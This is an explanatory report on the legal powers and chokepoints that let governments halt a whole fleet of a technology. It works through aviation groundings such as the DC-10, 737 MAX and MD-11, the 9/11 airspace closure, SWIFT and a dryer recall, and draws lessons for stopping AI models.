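# What makes it possible to shut down a whole technology: chokepoints and legal powers in aviation, nuclear energy and AI

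## What has to be in place before a whole fleet can be shut down?

A fleet shutdown is a halt to all units of one technology or type in a territory, ordered or requested at one time. It has to stop machines that are in use, belong to different owners and mostly show no sign of trouble at the time. In ordinary enforcement, an inspector finds a fault in one aircraft or plant and deals with its owner. A ban on new units leaves existing ones running. The best-known fleet shutdowns are in aviation and nuclear energy. The US Federal Aviation Administration barred the Boeing 737 MAX from flying in March 2019, and nuclear authorities have idled groups of reactors within days.

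A government's ability to shut down a whole fleet depends largely on arrangements made years earlier, often for another purpose. Regulators certify aircraft to keep unsafe designs out of the air, for example, but they can also suspend the certificate later to ground a fleet. Shutdown became a practical question for artificial intelligence (AI) in June 2026, when a US government order led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two of its models from all users. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) uses this case to warn against the phrase "kill switch", because stopping a technology takes more than a device. It also requires someone with the authority to stop it, and rules about when and on what evidence they can do so.

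### Orders, requests and voluntary halts

An authority with the legal power can order a halt. Operators who continue then break the law, and the halt lasts until the authority or a court lifts it. An authority that lacks the power, or prefers not to use it, can ask operators to stop. In 2026, OpenAI delayed a model release under protest at the US government's request; Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary agreements. Operators can also stop without being asked, and they can restart when they choose.

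These halts may look identical on the day, since the machines stand idle in every case, but only an order binds an operator that disagrees. If ten out of eleven airlines agree to park an aircraft type, the eleventh can keep flying it until it is ordered to stop. In practice the categories overlap. A request carries more weight when it comes from an office that could quickly issue an order, and companies quite often volunteer once an order is on its way.

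### Chokepoints and legal powers

A chokepoint is a point controlled by one or a few parties whose cooperation the activity needs to continue. Standing legal authority is a power, already in law before an emergency begins, to order a halt. Neither is much use alone. The party at a chokepoint can decline to act if no one has the legal power to order a halt, and officials who have a valid order but no chokepoint may have no practical way to make thousands of scattered operators obey it.

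In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) worked out a version of this for the world economy. As a network grows, new nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most ties, so a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic. Businesses build these hubs to save money. Governments later discover that whoever controls a hub can shut others out of the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. To use it, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies that let it tell the hub's owner what to do.

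The case of SWIFT involved both a chokepoint and the legal power to use it. SWIFT is a cooperative based near Brussels whose messages banks use to arrange international payments. By 2016, some 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries used it. In March 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, prohibited such messaging services for targeted Iranian institutions. SWIFT disconnected them, which locked Iran's major banks, including its central bank, out of the international payment system.

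With the internet, by contrast, the United States had many of the hubs but lacked the institutions to use them. Farrell and Newman cite one estimate that 70 percent of the world's web traffic passed through Amazon's cloud business in Northern Virginia. But American law and policy had committed the government to leaving online companies largely alone, so it had few tools for ordering them to cut anyone off. When a US official wanted Twitter to stay available during the Iranian protests of 2009, the official had to ask the company to delay a technical shutdown.

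The jurisdictions with power over a chokepoint can also disagree. In 2018 the United States wanted Iranian banks cut off from SWIFT again, but the EU did not. SWIFT was subject to pressure from both, and it cut off key Iranian institutions under the threat of US sanctions, so agreement between the two jurisdictions mattered less than the 2012 episode suggests. Chokepoints also don't last forever. Britain dominated the world's submarine telegraph cables before the First World War, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

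This theory is about states coercing other states, so it has to be applied to a technology with some care. An Iranian bank cut off from SWIFT could still serve customers at home, whereas a fleet shutdown requires the machines themselves to stop. Farrell and Newman also exclude goods that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure, which describes many machines.

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman came at a similar problem from domestic law. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on private parties who could disrupt someone else's misconduct by withholding their cooperation. The accountant who refuses to sign off a fraudulent company's books is the sort of person he had in mind. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four criteria:

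- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers will deter it.
- The gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to step in.
- The gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties. For a fleet shutdown, reliability is the hardest criterion to meet, because a supplier the operator can replace within a week is not a chokepoint. Detection matters less, because the order already specifies what has to stop. Harm to bystanders matters a good deal. An electricity company could stop a factory by cutting off the whole district, but everyone else there would lose power too.

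Zittrain's history of music file-sharing shows how much a shutdown can depend on having a central point to act on. Napster let people copy songs directly between home computers, but they needed its central server to find out who held which song. The service had more than 80 million registered users at its height in February 2001. The record companies could act against the whole network without finding those users, because an injunction against one company covered the server they all depended on. Later file-sharing software often had no central service of that kind, which left much less for a court order to act on. The law was at least as strong as it had been against Napster when the US Supreme Court ruled against one distributor, Grokster, in 2005, but according to Zittrain the company's loss had no practical impact on the distribution and use of such software.

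There is some evidence of both legal and technical gaps in AI. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible in principle, the legal authority to intervene was mostly missing for deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, while the technical capacity was mostly missing for vehicles, robots and autonomous agents. Machine classification of a public incident database gives rough proportions at best, but the split is wide enough that a single remedy seems unlikely to close both gaps.

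### Six conditions

The following checklist combines these arguments with what aviation and nuclear regulators do in practice. Neither Farrell and Newman nor Kraakman proposes it in this form.

1. A revocable permission: a certificate, licence or permit without which operation is unlawful and which an authority can suspend. Once the authority suspends it, carrying on is itself the offence, and nobody has to prove that a particular unit is dangerous.
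2. A legal category that picks out every unit. The order has to describe its target so that an operator, or an inspector standing next to the machine, can tell whether it is covered.
3. Few and known operators. Officials need names and addresses, and few enough of them to check.
4. A shared service that the units cannot do without, such as air traffic control. Its provider can refuse to serve an operator who ignores the order. This is the chokepoint in its plainest form.
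5. A power to act at once, with review afterwards. If the law requires a hearing before the halt, the fleet keeps running during the hearing.
6. Territory that covers the units. An order generally binds within the issuing state's jurisdiction, and a unit that can operate from elsewhere may escape it.

These conditions can partly substitute for each other. Napster's users were many and hard to identify, but the service could be shut down because they all relied on its central server. A regulator with a complete list of forty licensed operators may hardly need a shared service to halt them. How easily a technology can be halted therefore depends on which of the six conditions are missing and whether anything else makes up for them, not just on how many it meets.

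The checklist also leaves out the decision to act. Perez devotes half of his framework to evidence, asking what should trigger a stop and whose knowledge should count. Those questions are separate from the capacity to stop, as one of his cases shows. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, his clothing caught in the steps, and he died ten days later. Riders had passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was free to use.

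### The checklist applied to a tumble dryer

With household appliances, unlike aircraft, a government can be quite sure that a model is dangerous and still fail to stop people from using it. In 2015 Whirlpool told British owners of certain dryers to unplug them until it could correct a fault. UK Parliament's *Urgent question as half-million unsafe tumble driers recalled* links the fault to as many as 750 fires over eleven years and puts the number of affected machines at up to 5.3 million.

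Households don't need permission to run a dryer, so the regulator had no permission to suspend. The manufacturer had not needed official approval either. A technical expert told MPs that electrical goods reach the market on a declaration that they comply with the law, according to the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *The safety of electrical goods in the UK follow-up* (2019). The dryers were also hard to identify. They carried several brand names, and Whirlpool had not published a full list of models. London Fire Brigade staff who visited homes had trouble identifying a dryer's make and model about a quarter of the time.

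Finding the owners was harder still. Only one in three electrical products is registered with its maker, according to evidence at the same hearing, and people give dryers away or sell them second-hand. One MP on the committee said, "We do not know where these machines are." Dryers do depend on a shared service, electricity, but a supplier cannot cut off a dryer without cutting off the whole home. Only the territorial condition was fully met, since the machines were in British homes.

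The product-safety regulator had the legal power to order a recall of Whirlpool tumble dryers, but could not use it at once. The Chartered Trading Standards Institute's *Whirlpool to immediately issue full product recall of 800,000 dangerous tumble dryers* (2019) records that on 4 June 2019 the regulator told the company it intended to order a recall of as many as 800,000 unmodified machines. In *2019 Statement on Recall of Tumble Dryers*, Tolhurst (2019), the responsible minister, said the law required ten days' notice of that intention. Whirlpool then agreed to run the recall voluntarily from 11 July.

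By 5 October 2021, over two years later, Whirlpool had resolved 126,975 cases, according to its own figures in the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Whirlpool tumble dryer recall update* (2021). That is about 16 percent of the regulator's upper estimate of 800,000, or 42 percent of Whirlpool's lowest figure of 300,000. Owners had presumably scrapped some of the others, but nobody could say how many.

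The American experience is similar. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can legally require recalls, but firms conduct most of them voluntarily. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65 percent across 865 closed cases. That rate includes goods still with manufacturers, distributors and shops. Recalls work best when they notify owners directly, which requires someone to have the owners' names.

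### How an AI model is built and served

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It starts out as an enormous set of numbers with no useful values. Its developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, collects text and other data and runs a program that has the model predict pieces of that data, measures the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The developer then trains the model further on example answers and graded tasks to make it usable. A chip maker such as Nvidia designs the chips and has other firms manufacture them. The chips sit in data centres that belong either to the developer or to a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft that rents out computing power. Their electricity comes from a supplier or an on-site power plant.

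When training ends, the developer saves the model's weights, the numbers set during training, as files. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. To serve the public, the developer or a cloud provider loads copies onto chips in several data centres. A user's question goes over the internet to one of those copies, and the chips run the model to produce an answer, a step called inference, which is then sent back. The user never holds the weights, so a developer can cut off all its customers together by closing its own service and having its cloud partners do the same. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so people run copies on machines the developer does not control and may not know about. Every copy still needs chips and electricity, but a chip maker normally has no part in running a chip after selling it.

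## What lets an aviation regulator ground every aircraft of one type?

An American airliner can fly legally only while a set of official approvals is in force. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues those approvals and can suspend them. In an emergency, it can do so without holding a hearing first. It can also forbid flight directly. The FAA has used these powers to ground whole types of airliner, and in each case below it acted before anyone had established the cause of the crash.

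### The chain of permissions

The approvals build on one another:

1. The FAA reviews a new design against its safety standards and issues a type certificate. This is its approval of the design, and the approval of each aircraft of that design depends on it.
2. It issues a production certificate once the manufacturer has shown that it can build aircraft to the approved design.
3. It issues an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft, which must conform to the type certificate and be in a condition for safe operation.
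4. It issues an operating certificate to each airline.

According to the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, a single FAA office handles designs, factories and individual aircraft, while other parts of the agency oversee airlines and pilots. The same office issues airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to correct an unsafe condition in every aircraft of a stated type. A directive can forbid flight until the owner has complied.

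Federal law forbids anyone to fly a civil aircraft without a current airworthiness certificate, or to run an airline without an operating certificate. Flying is therefore illegal by default, unlike using a tumble dryer, and the FAA can ground an aircraft by suspending a certificate, without a new law from Congress.

The FAA can ground a single aircraft by suspending its airworthiness certificate. Shackelford, a law firm, describes a helicopter imported in 2004 whose certificate the FAA later suspended, alleging that the helicopter did not meet the legal conditions for having one. A type certificate lets the agency ground hundreds of aircraft at once, because they all rely on the same approved design.

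### Acting first and holding the hearing later

Suspending a certificate is normally slow because the holder has a right to be heard. *Case Notes* (Allen, Leachman and colleagues, 1976) describes the rules in the 1970s under the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. Section 609 let the FAA's head, the Administrator, suspend or revoke any certificate if safety and the public interest required it. The Administrator first had to give reasons and let the holder respond. The holder could then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and the appeal put the suspension on hold.

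In an emergency, the Administrator could skip the hearing, and the suspension stayed in force during the appeal, which the NTSB had 60 days to decide. The holder could then go to court. Section 1005(a) separately let the Administrator issue any order needed to meet a safety emergency "with or without notice, hearing, or the making or filing of a report."

Officials had mostly used the emergency procedure against individual pilots and mechanics. One such case, which reached the courts in 1958, involved a pilot who kept flying after a suspension. By 1974 the FAA was using the procedure against a whole company, the commuter airline Air East, after a crash that killed twelve people and a seven-week investigation of the airline's safety practices. Air East argued that losing its certificate without a prior hearing violated due process, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in 1975.

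Some judges did ask for evidence. In 1973 one blocked an emergency action against an air taxi firm because the FAA had declared an emergency without offering anything to support it. Another court upheld the seizure of an aircraft, but warned that judges should not accept that an emergency existed just because the agency had invoked safety. So the FAA needs some evidence it can show a court, although the groundings below suggest that quite weak evidence can be enough.

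### Three instruments

The FAA has three main ways to ground an aircraft type. All are immediately effective orders, which bind at once, and any hearing or court review comes afterwards.

| | Suspension of the type certificate | Emergency order | Emergency airworthiness directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | DC-10, 1979 | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | MD-11, 2025 |
| What it acts on | Approval of the design | Flight itself | A condition each aircraft must meet before it flies again |
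| Legal basis | Sections 609 and 1005(a) of the 1958 Act | 49 U.S.C. 40113(a) and 46105(c) | 49 U.S.C. 44701, plus an exception to the usual rule-making procedure |
| What the FAA must find | Safety and the public interest require suspension, and there is an emergency | A safety emergency requires immediate action | An unsafe condition is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design, and there is good cause to skip prior public comment |
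| When it binds | On the date of the order | Immediately | When each owner or operator receives it |
| Review | NTSB within 60 days, then a court | Court, on a petition filed within 60 days | Public comment afterwards, and a court |

### The DC-10, 1979: suspending the type certificate

On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine and the pylon that held it to the wing as it took off from Chicago. The crash killed all 271 people on board and two on the ground. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979), the FAA first issued an airworthiness directive on 28 May that required a visual check of the pylons. It widened the checks the next day, and on 4 June it ordered new ones for certain aircraft on which mechanics had removed and reinstalled the engines and pylons.

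That last group mattered because some airlines, as a shortcut, removed the engine and pylon as one unit with a forklift, and a misalignment of a fraction of an inch during reinstallation could crack the mounting. McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, recommended removing the engine first and then the pylon. On the evening of 5 June the FAA confirmed cracks in two more American Airlines DC-10s, according to a later D.C. Circuit judgment, *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (1981). Earlier inspections had missed them. The FAA at first thought that maintenance had not caused these cracks, which would have suggested a design problem that could affect every DC-10. After reviewing reports of the maintenance work, it concluded that maintenance had caused them.

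At 2:20 a.m. on 6 June the Administrator, Langhorne Bond, decided to suspend the DC-10's type certificate, A22WE, until the FAA could establish that the aircraft met its certification standards. In the order, much of which the accident report reproduces, Bond found that an emergency existed, but he said only that he had "reason to believe" the DC-10 "may not" meet the requirements for a type certificate, given the cracks and a preliminary FAA review of the original certification data.

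The FAA's order suspended the DC-10's type certificate. According to the D.C. Circuit, it also made the airworthiness certificate of each US-registered DC-10 ineffective. That may explain why The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, writes instead that the FAA revoked the jet's airworthiness certificate. By The Air Current's count, the order grounded 138 aircraft at US airlines.

An FAA official went to the Los Angeles office of McDonnell Douglas's president at 3:48 a.m. and handed him the order. The company called the decision "extreme and unwarranted" and said the defects had appeared only on the earlier, shorter-range version of the DC-10. But Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* noted that the engine and pylon assembly was almost identical on all three versions. Because one type certificate covered all three, the FAA did not have to prove a fault in each.

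Before the FAA grounded the DC-10, the Airline Passengers Association, a company that sold flight insurance to travellers, had asked federal judges in two separate actions to make the agency do so. One judge deferred to the FAA. The other, Aubrey Robinson, ordered a grounding, reasoning that passengers might suffer irreparable damage while "all the airlines lose is money." The FAA persuaded Robinson to postpone the order until a hearing the next day, but the new cracks then led it to ground the aircraft itself. When the FAA was ready to lift the grounding, it had to wait 24 hours before flights resumed so that Robinson could review its findings, according to Papers Past's *DC 10 ban may be lifted today*.

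Airlines challenged the suspension after the DC-10s were grounded. *Blow to DC10 hopes* (Bloxham, 1979) reported that William Fowler, an administrative law judge for the NTSB, sided with an airline application in July and ruled that the suspension would end in 48 hours unless the FAA won an appeal to the full board. An FAA lawyer replied that the aircraft would stay grounded anyway, because the agency had a second legal basis, a separate order barring them from taking off or landing in the United States.

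The FAA lifted the suspension on 13 July, 37 days after the grounding began and before the appeal was finished, and replaced it with directives that required inspections before further flight. The separate order had also covered foreign-registered DC-10s. The D.C. Circuit held that part unlawful in 1981, about two years after the FAA had withdrawn it. Court review can settle what the agency may do in future, but here it came too late to affect the grounding.

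In its report, adopted that December, the NTSB blamed the loss of the engine on damage from improper maintenance, which supported McDonnell Douglas's point about the airlines' procedures. But it also listed the design's vulnerability to such damage as a contributing cause.

### The 737 MAX, 2019: forbidding flight

The FAA used a different instrument, an emergency order, to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Acting Administrator Daniel Elwell issued the order on 13 March. *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) fills barely two pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

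The order rested on two provisions. 49 U.S.C. 40113(a) lets the Administrator take necessary action, including issuing orders, to carry out the agency's safety duties, and 46105(c), the modern version of section 1005(a), allows orders to take effect immediately in an emergency. Elwell prohibited operation of the aircraft without changing its type certificate. The ban applied to US airlines flying the MAX anywhere and to anyone flying one in US territory.

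The order allowed the aircraft that were in the air at that moment to continue to their "soonest planned landing," after which they "may not again takeoff." Operators could still ask for special permits to fly an empty aircraft to a storage or repair base.

The FAA had two pieces of new evidence on the day it acted: information from the wreckage in Ethiopia about the aircraft's configuration just after takeoff, and refined satellite tracking data of its flight path. Together they indicated "some similarities" between the two crashes, which the FAA wrote warranted further investigation of "the possibility of a shared cause." The FAA did not identify a defect, and the law did not require it to. The evidence was about as tentative as Bond's in 1979, although the FAA had cracked parts to point to then.

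An operator that ignored the order risked a civil penalty for every flight, up to $13,333 for a small business. That would not deter a large airline, but the FAA could also revoke the pilots' certificates and the airline's operating certificate, which would stop its other aircraft too. The order itself suspended no certificates, but the FAA's power to revoke them gave operators a stronger reason to obey it.

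Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to petition a federal appeals court to review the emergency order. The order could not be appealed to the NTSB, which may be one reason for the FAA to prefer this kind of order, since an NTSB appeal had nearly ended the DC-10 suspension. The FAA rescinded the order in November 2020, after 20 months, and replaced it for the existing US fleet with an airworthiness directive that required corrective action before further flight.

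### The MD-11, 2025: an emergency airworthiness directive

On 4 November 2025 a UPS cargo plane lost its left engine and pylon as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and twelve people on the ground. The aircraft was an MD-11, a later development of the DC-10.

UPS announced late on 7 November that it was grounding its MD-11s (Brennan, Katz and FitzGerald, 2025, *FAA Orders Grounding of MD-11 Planes After Kentucky Crash*). The next day, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that made UPS's voluntary grounding mandatory and extended it to FedEx, Western Global and every other US operator of the type.

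A directive is a rule, and a US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. It can skip those steps if it finds "good cause". In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), the FAA explained that the danger was too severe to wait for comments. It had already sent the directive to all known US owners and operators, who were each bound on receipt. Publication then made the directive binding on anyone the FAA had missed. The Acting Administrator had personally signed the MAX order, but a deputy director of one FAA division signed the published version of the 2025 directive. By then, the agency could apparently ground a type as part of its regular work.

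The directive prohibited further flight until the owner had inspected the aircraft and corrected any faults "using a method approved by" a named FAA manager. The FAA did not approve a method until the following May, so a directive that was formally an inspection requirement grounded the aircraft for six months. Ferry flights also needed that manager's approval, which made the directive stricter on them than the MAX order.

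The FAA estimated that the directive affected 109 aircraft on the US register. Investigators did not yet know why the engine came off. The legal test was whether the unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design, and the FAA found that it was.

Six days later the agency extended the grounding to the DC-10 and the MD-10, a modernised DC-10, although no accident involving either aircraft had prompted this. In a second notice, also called *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), the FAA explained that their engine and pylon structure was similar in design to the MD-11's. The extension raised the number of registered aircraft covered from 109 to 167. Flight-tracking data suggested that it would affect only eight US aircraft in practice, according to Ryan in *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10*, so many of the additional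 aircraft were evidently not in use. The FAA could define the grounding by a shared component because it holds design records for every certified type.

The explanation for the crash emerged slowly. In July 2026, the NTSB released documents about bearings inside the pylons. Boeing, which took over responsibility for the MD-11 when it merged with McDonnell Douglas, had recommended detailed inspections years earlier. UPS never required them because, it told investigators, Boeing had wrongly advised that a bearing failure would not endanger a flight, according to Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*. If the FAA had waited for this evidence, the aircraft would have kept flying for months.

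In May 2026 the FAA approved Boeing's procedure for returning the MD-11 to service, and FedEx resumed flights that month. UPS had already retired its MD-11s, according to Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review*. The aviation blog Flying411 says the fix includes a new bearing in the mounting of each wing pylon. FedEx had most of its 29 MD-11s back in service by 30 September and plans to retire them all by 2032, according to Reuters' *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026). One of FedEx's MD-11s overran a runway in Miami in late November, and the NTSB is investigating.

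### Having the power and using it

Having the legal authority to ground an aircraft doesn't make a regulator use it. The FAA could have grounded the MAX at any time after the Ethiopian crash, and arguably after the Indonesian one. China grounded the type first, on 10 March according to The Air Current, and European regulators followed on 12 March. The United States was the last country to do so, according to AVweb's *FAA Brass Overruled Engineers On MAX Grounding*.

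In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that engineers in the FAA office overseeing Boeing had recommended grounding the MAX during the investigation because the two crashes looked similar. Senior officials decided to wait for better data. According to Airlinerwatch (2023), one engineer had drafted an estimate that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard, but the draft was unfinished and managers had not reviewed it. In the meantime, the FAA issued a notice defending its decision to let the MAX fly.

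The officials had a case for not grounding the aircraft, since Wallace notes in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation* that some data suggested the crashes did not involve the same system. Nobody knew on 11 March whether that was right. But the FAA's grounding order two days later cited only a possible shared cause, and its engineers had already been pointing to similarities. The officials seem to have wanted more certainty than the law required. The inspector general also found that FAA engineers did not all receive the same guidance or training on assessing risk, according to AVweb, so two offices with the same facts might well have reached different conclusions.

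The FAA under Bond had hesitated similarly in 1979. It ordered inspections and let the aircraft return to flight, then restricted only those that mechanics had serviced with the forklift method. It also opposed a full grounding in court. Bond later explained that the last cracks had changed the assessment from a "high likelihood of no risk" to "a sufficient likelihood of risk." The president of the pilots' union told Time that "the fight against FAA lethargy is just beginning."

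This limits what legal authority can do, and a regulator that also has to consider airlines' losses and stranded passengers will probably always be tempted to wait. But the existing power greatly shortened the delay. Bond decided at 2:20 a.m., and the grounding was in force that day. In 2019 the new wreckage evidence and the order came on the same day. If the FAA had needed a new statute, or even an ordinary suspension hearing, the aircraft would have kept flying after officials had decided to ground them.

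A regulator's power to ground aircraft also lets outsiders press it to act. The passengers' association could go to court in 1979 because the FAA had the power to ground the DC-10, and a judge came close to making the agency use it. Such pressure does not always work. On 24 April 2026, the congressman for Louisville urged the FAA to issue an emergency directive permanently grounding the MD-11 (McGarvey, 2026). About two weeks later, FedEx was flying the aircraft again with the FAA's approval.

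## Why did grounding orders reach every aircraft?

The FAA could ground an aircraft type with a few pages, but airlines still had to hear about the order and park their aircraft. They did so quickly with the DC-10, the 737 MAX and the MD-11. The FAA had to reach only a small number of companies, and it already knew who they were. To operate, they all needed controllers, airports and others who would have noticed a violation.

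### How many operators each order had to reach

The 138 DC-10s grounded in the United States in 1979 belonged to just eight airlines, according to The Air Current. Airlines and regulators abroad then grounded DC-10s too, bringing the worldwide total to about 274.

The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), sent to foreign regulators a week after the grounding order, put the 737 MAX fleet at 387 aircraft worldwide, 74 of them on the US register. It also named all 59 operators in a single paragraph. American Airlines had 24 of the US aircraft and Southwest had 34, which leaves 16 for United and any private owners. Press reports sometimes confuse the US and worldwide fleets. FreightWaves' *U.S. airlines, Boeing ground all 737 MAX aircraft after FAA reversal*, for example, attributes 371 aircraft to US airlines, but that was Boeing's worldwide figure.

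Only three companies still operated the MD-11 in 2025. UPS had about 26 and FedEx 28, according to Transport and Logistics ME's *UPS and FedEx Ground MD-11 Freighters for Safety Review*. Western Global, a small Florida carrier, had 12 and was flying six, according to FreightWaves' *FAA grounds all MD-11 freighter aircraft for inspection*. The aviation data company ch-aviation lists 58 at FedEx alone. That figure and the FAA's estimate of 109 in total probably include aircraft in storage. The differences hardly affected enforcement, because the directive covered every MD-11 and each company knew which aircraft it had.

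### What a disobedient airline would face

Suppose an airline had decided to fly a grounded 737 MAX from Chicago to Dallas. An inspector at the airport could look up the aircraft's registration number and confirm that the order covered it. The airline would have to file a flight plan stating the aircraft's type. A controller would then have to clear the flight, and the pilots would need further permission to taxi and take off. The airport and the fuel supplier could also refuse to help. A quiet airfield would not help much, because an airliner needs a long runway, fuel and somewhere to load its passengers.

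An airline that ignored a grounding might also lose its insurance coverage. US airlines must carry liability insurance to operate, and aviation policies commonly exclude aircraft without valid airworthiness approval. The airline might therefore have to pay for a crash itself, soon after other crashes had led the regulator to ground that type of aircraft.

An airline that defied a grounding order would also have risked the rest of its business, because the FAA could revoke its operating certificate. MAX aircraft made less than 1 percent of American's daily flights and less than 5 percent of Southwest's, according to FreightWaves, so either company would have put at least 95 percent of its flights at risk to keep the rest. No US airline appears to have tried this, so it's impossible to know which obstacle would have stopped one. The threat to the certificate was probably enough to deter the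 large airlines.

### Air traffic control as a chokepoint

Air traffic control is a chokepoint even for orders that don't concern a particular aircraft type. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Transportation Emergency Response Factsheet* (2021) describes the FAA as both the country's civil aviation authority and its main provider of air navigation services, which include air traffic control. The FAA can therefore instruct its own staff, whereas governments that wanted Iranian banks cut off from SWIFT had to put pressure on a separate organisation.

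The FAA used existing legal powers to close US airspace to civil aircraft after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Federal law gives the government "exclusive sovereignty of airspace of the United States" (U.S. Code, *Sovereignty and use of airspace*, 2021). An FAA regulation, 14 CFR 91.137, allowed temporary flight restrictions around a disaster or hazard. Another, 14 CFR 91.139, covered emergencies that affected the FAA's ability to run air traffic control. Once the agency issued a notice to pilots under 91.139, nobody could fly in the designated airspace except as the notice allowed. Notice FDC 1/9731 applied these powers to the whole country.

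The FAA had stretched rules it normally used for smaller areas, and a private pilot, Corby Somerville, later challenged this. The NTSB rejected the challenge in its *Opinion and Order* (2004), calling the notice "a reasonable response to a hazard of unknown scope." It added that the FAA did not have to write emergency rules before using the ones it had.

The government did not have to pay a heliport operator that lost its business. Air Pegasus ran a heliport in Washington, D.C., where the flight restrictions continued after most of the country had reopened, and it gave up its lease a year later. In *Air Pegasus of D.C., Inc. v. United States* (2005), the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that the company had no property right in the airspace above the heliport, so it could not claim compensation. One judge dissented. The decision matters because officials would have a strong reason to hesitate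 before ordering a halt if they expected to compensate every business they stopped.

### Who gave the order, and how it reached the pilots

The FAA managed national traffic from one Command Center near Washington's Dulles airport. It could direct 17,500 controllers, according to *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001), in the aviation trade publication AIN. The Command Center passed instructions to regional centres, whose controllers were already talking to the pilots in their areas by radio, so nobody had to find the aircraft or work out whom to call. Controllers landed about 4,500 aircraft this way. The airspace was clear by 12:16 p.m., according to *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), although AIN cites field reports of landings in the continental United States as late as 2:07 p.m.

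The FAA's New York centre had already stopped departures in its own area when Ben Sliney, the Command Center's operations manager, stopped them nationwide. He then ordered every aircraft to land. It was his first day in the job, and he gave both orders without first going through headquarters. Sliney told the 9/11 Commission (2004) that he believed he had the authority, and Monte Belger, then the FAA's deputy head, agreed. AIN (2007) instead attributes the national orders to the FAA Administrator and the Transportation Secretary. Both accounts may be partly right, since Belger testified that officials in the Transportation Department were reaching the same conclusion at the same time.

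Ground stops, which are orders to stop departures, were routine. Belger said the Command Center made such decisions daily, though never on this scale, and Sliney called the national ground stop "a natural extension of the smaller scope ground stops." A plan for clearing the skies in a defence emergency had existed since 1971, but AIN writes that the officials in charge probably didn't know about it.

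Familiarity with ground stops may have mattered a great deal. That same morning, Boston controllers asked the Command Center to issue a nationwide warning about cockpit security, a less familiar request. The organisation that was able to land thousands of aircraft lost track of it. According to a member of the commission, no warning went out. Two Command Center managers testified that the request had never reached them.

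The government has since formalised the emergency plan. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Plan for the Emergency Security Control of Air Traffic (ESCAT)* (2006), certain military commanders can order restrictions on air traffic after consulting the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration. The FAA carries out the order through its Command Center and regional centres. Each regional centre must keep a plan for quickly landing or diverting all aircraft and review it every year. The agencies must test the system at least annually.

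### Flights that did not need a controller

The closure worked less well on small private aircraft. The United States had about 460 airports with control towers in 2001 and more than 15,000 without them, according to AIN. A private pilot could often take off from an untowered airport in good weather without speaking to a controller.

Somerville did so on 11 September, when he flew about 17 miles from an airstrip near his home in Washington state to buy fuel, and then flew back. He had heard about the attacks but did not check for notices. A mechanic at the other airport testified that he had told Somerville about the grounding before the return flight, which Somerville denied. Somerville argued that he had not been in the air traffic control system at all. The NTSB replied that the system covered the whole country in one sense or another, and that his transponder, a device that helps controllers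 track an aircraft, had been on. It upheld a 240-day suspension of his pilot certificate in March 2004, two and a half years after the flights. The order applied to him as much as to any airline, but he did not need a controller's permission to fly.

Other private pilots seem to have broken the continuing ban by accident. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) describes pilots who relied on one official notice and took off just after another had prohibited their flights. Towers turned back some aircraft that were still taxiing, and F-16 fighters intercepted others in the air. In Texas, a student and flight instructor returned to base after an intercept. Enforcing an order with fighter jets is expensive and would not work for long against thousands of deliberate violators.

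### UPS and FedEx stopped before the directive

When a few companies operate a whole fleet, halting it may not require an order. UPS and FedEx grounded their MD-11s on Boeing's recommendation the evening before the FAA issued its directive, according to *UPS, FedEx ground planes after Louisville crash* (Hubenko, 2025).

Those two corporate decisions had already grounded more than 50 aircraft, so the directive's immediate effect was small and may have been limited largely to Western Global's six active aircraft. Its later effect was larger, because it prevented UPS and FedEx from reversing their own decisions when the Christmas shipping season got busy. Nobody knows how long they would have kept their planes grounded without it.

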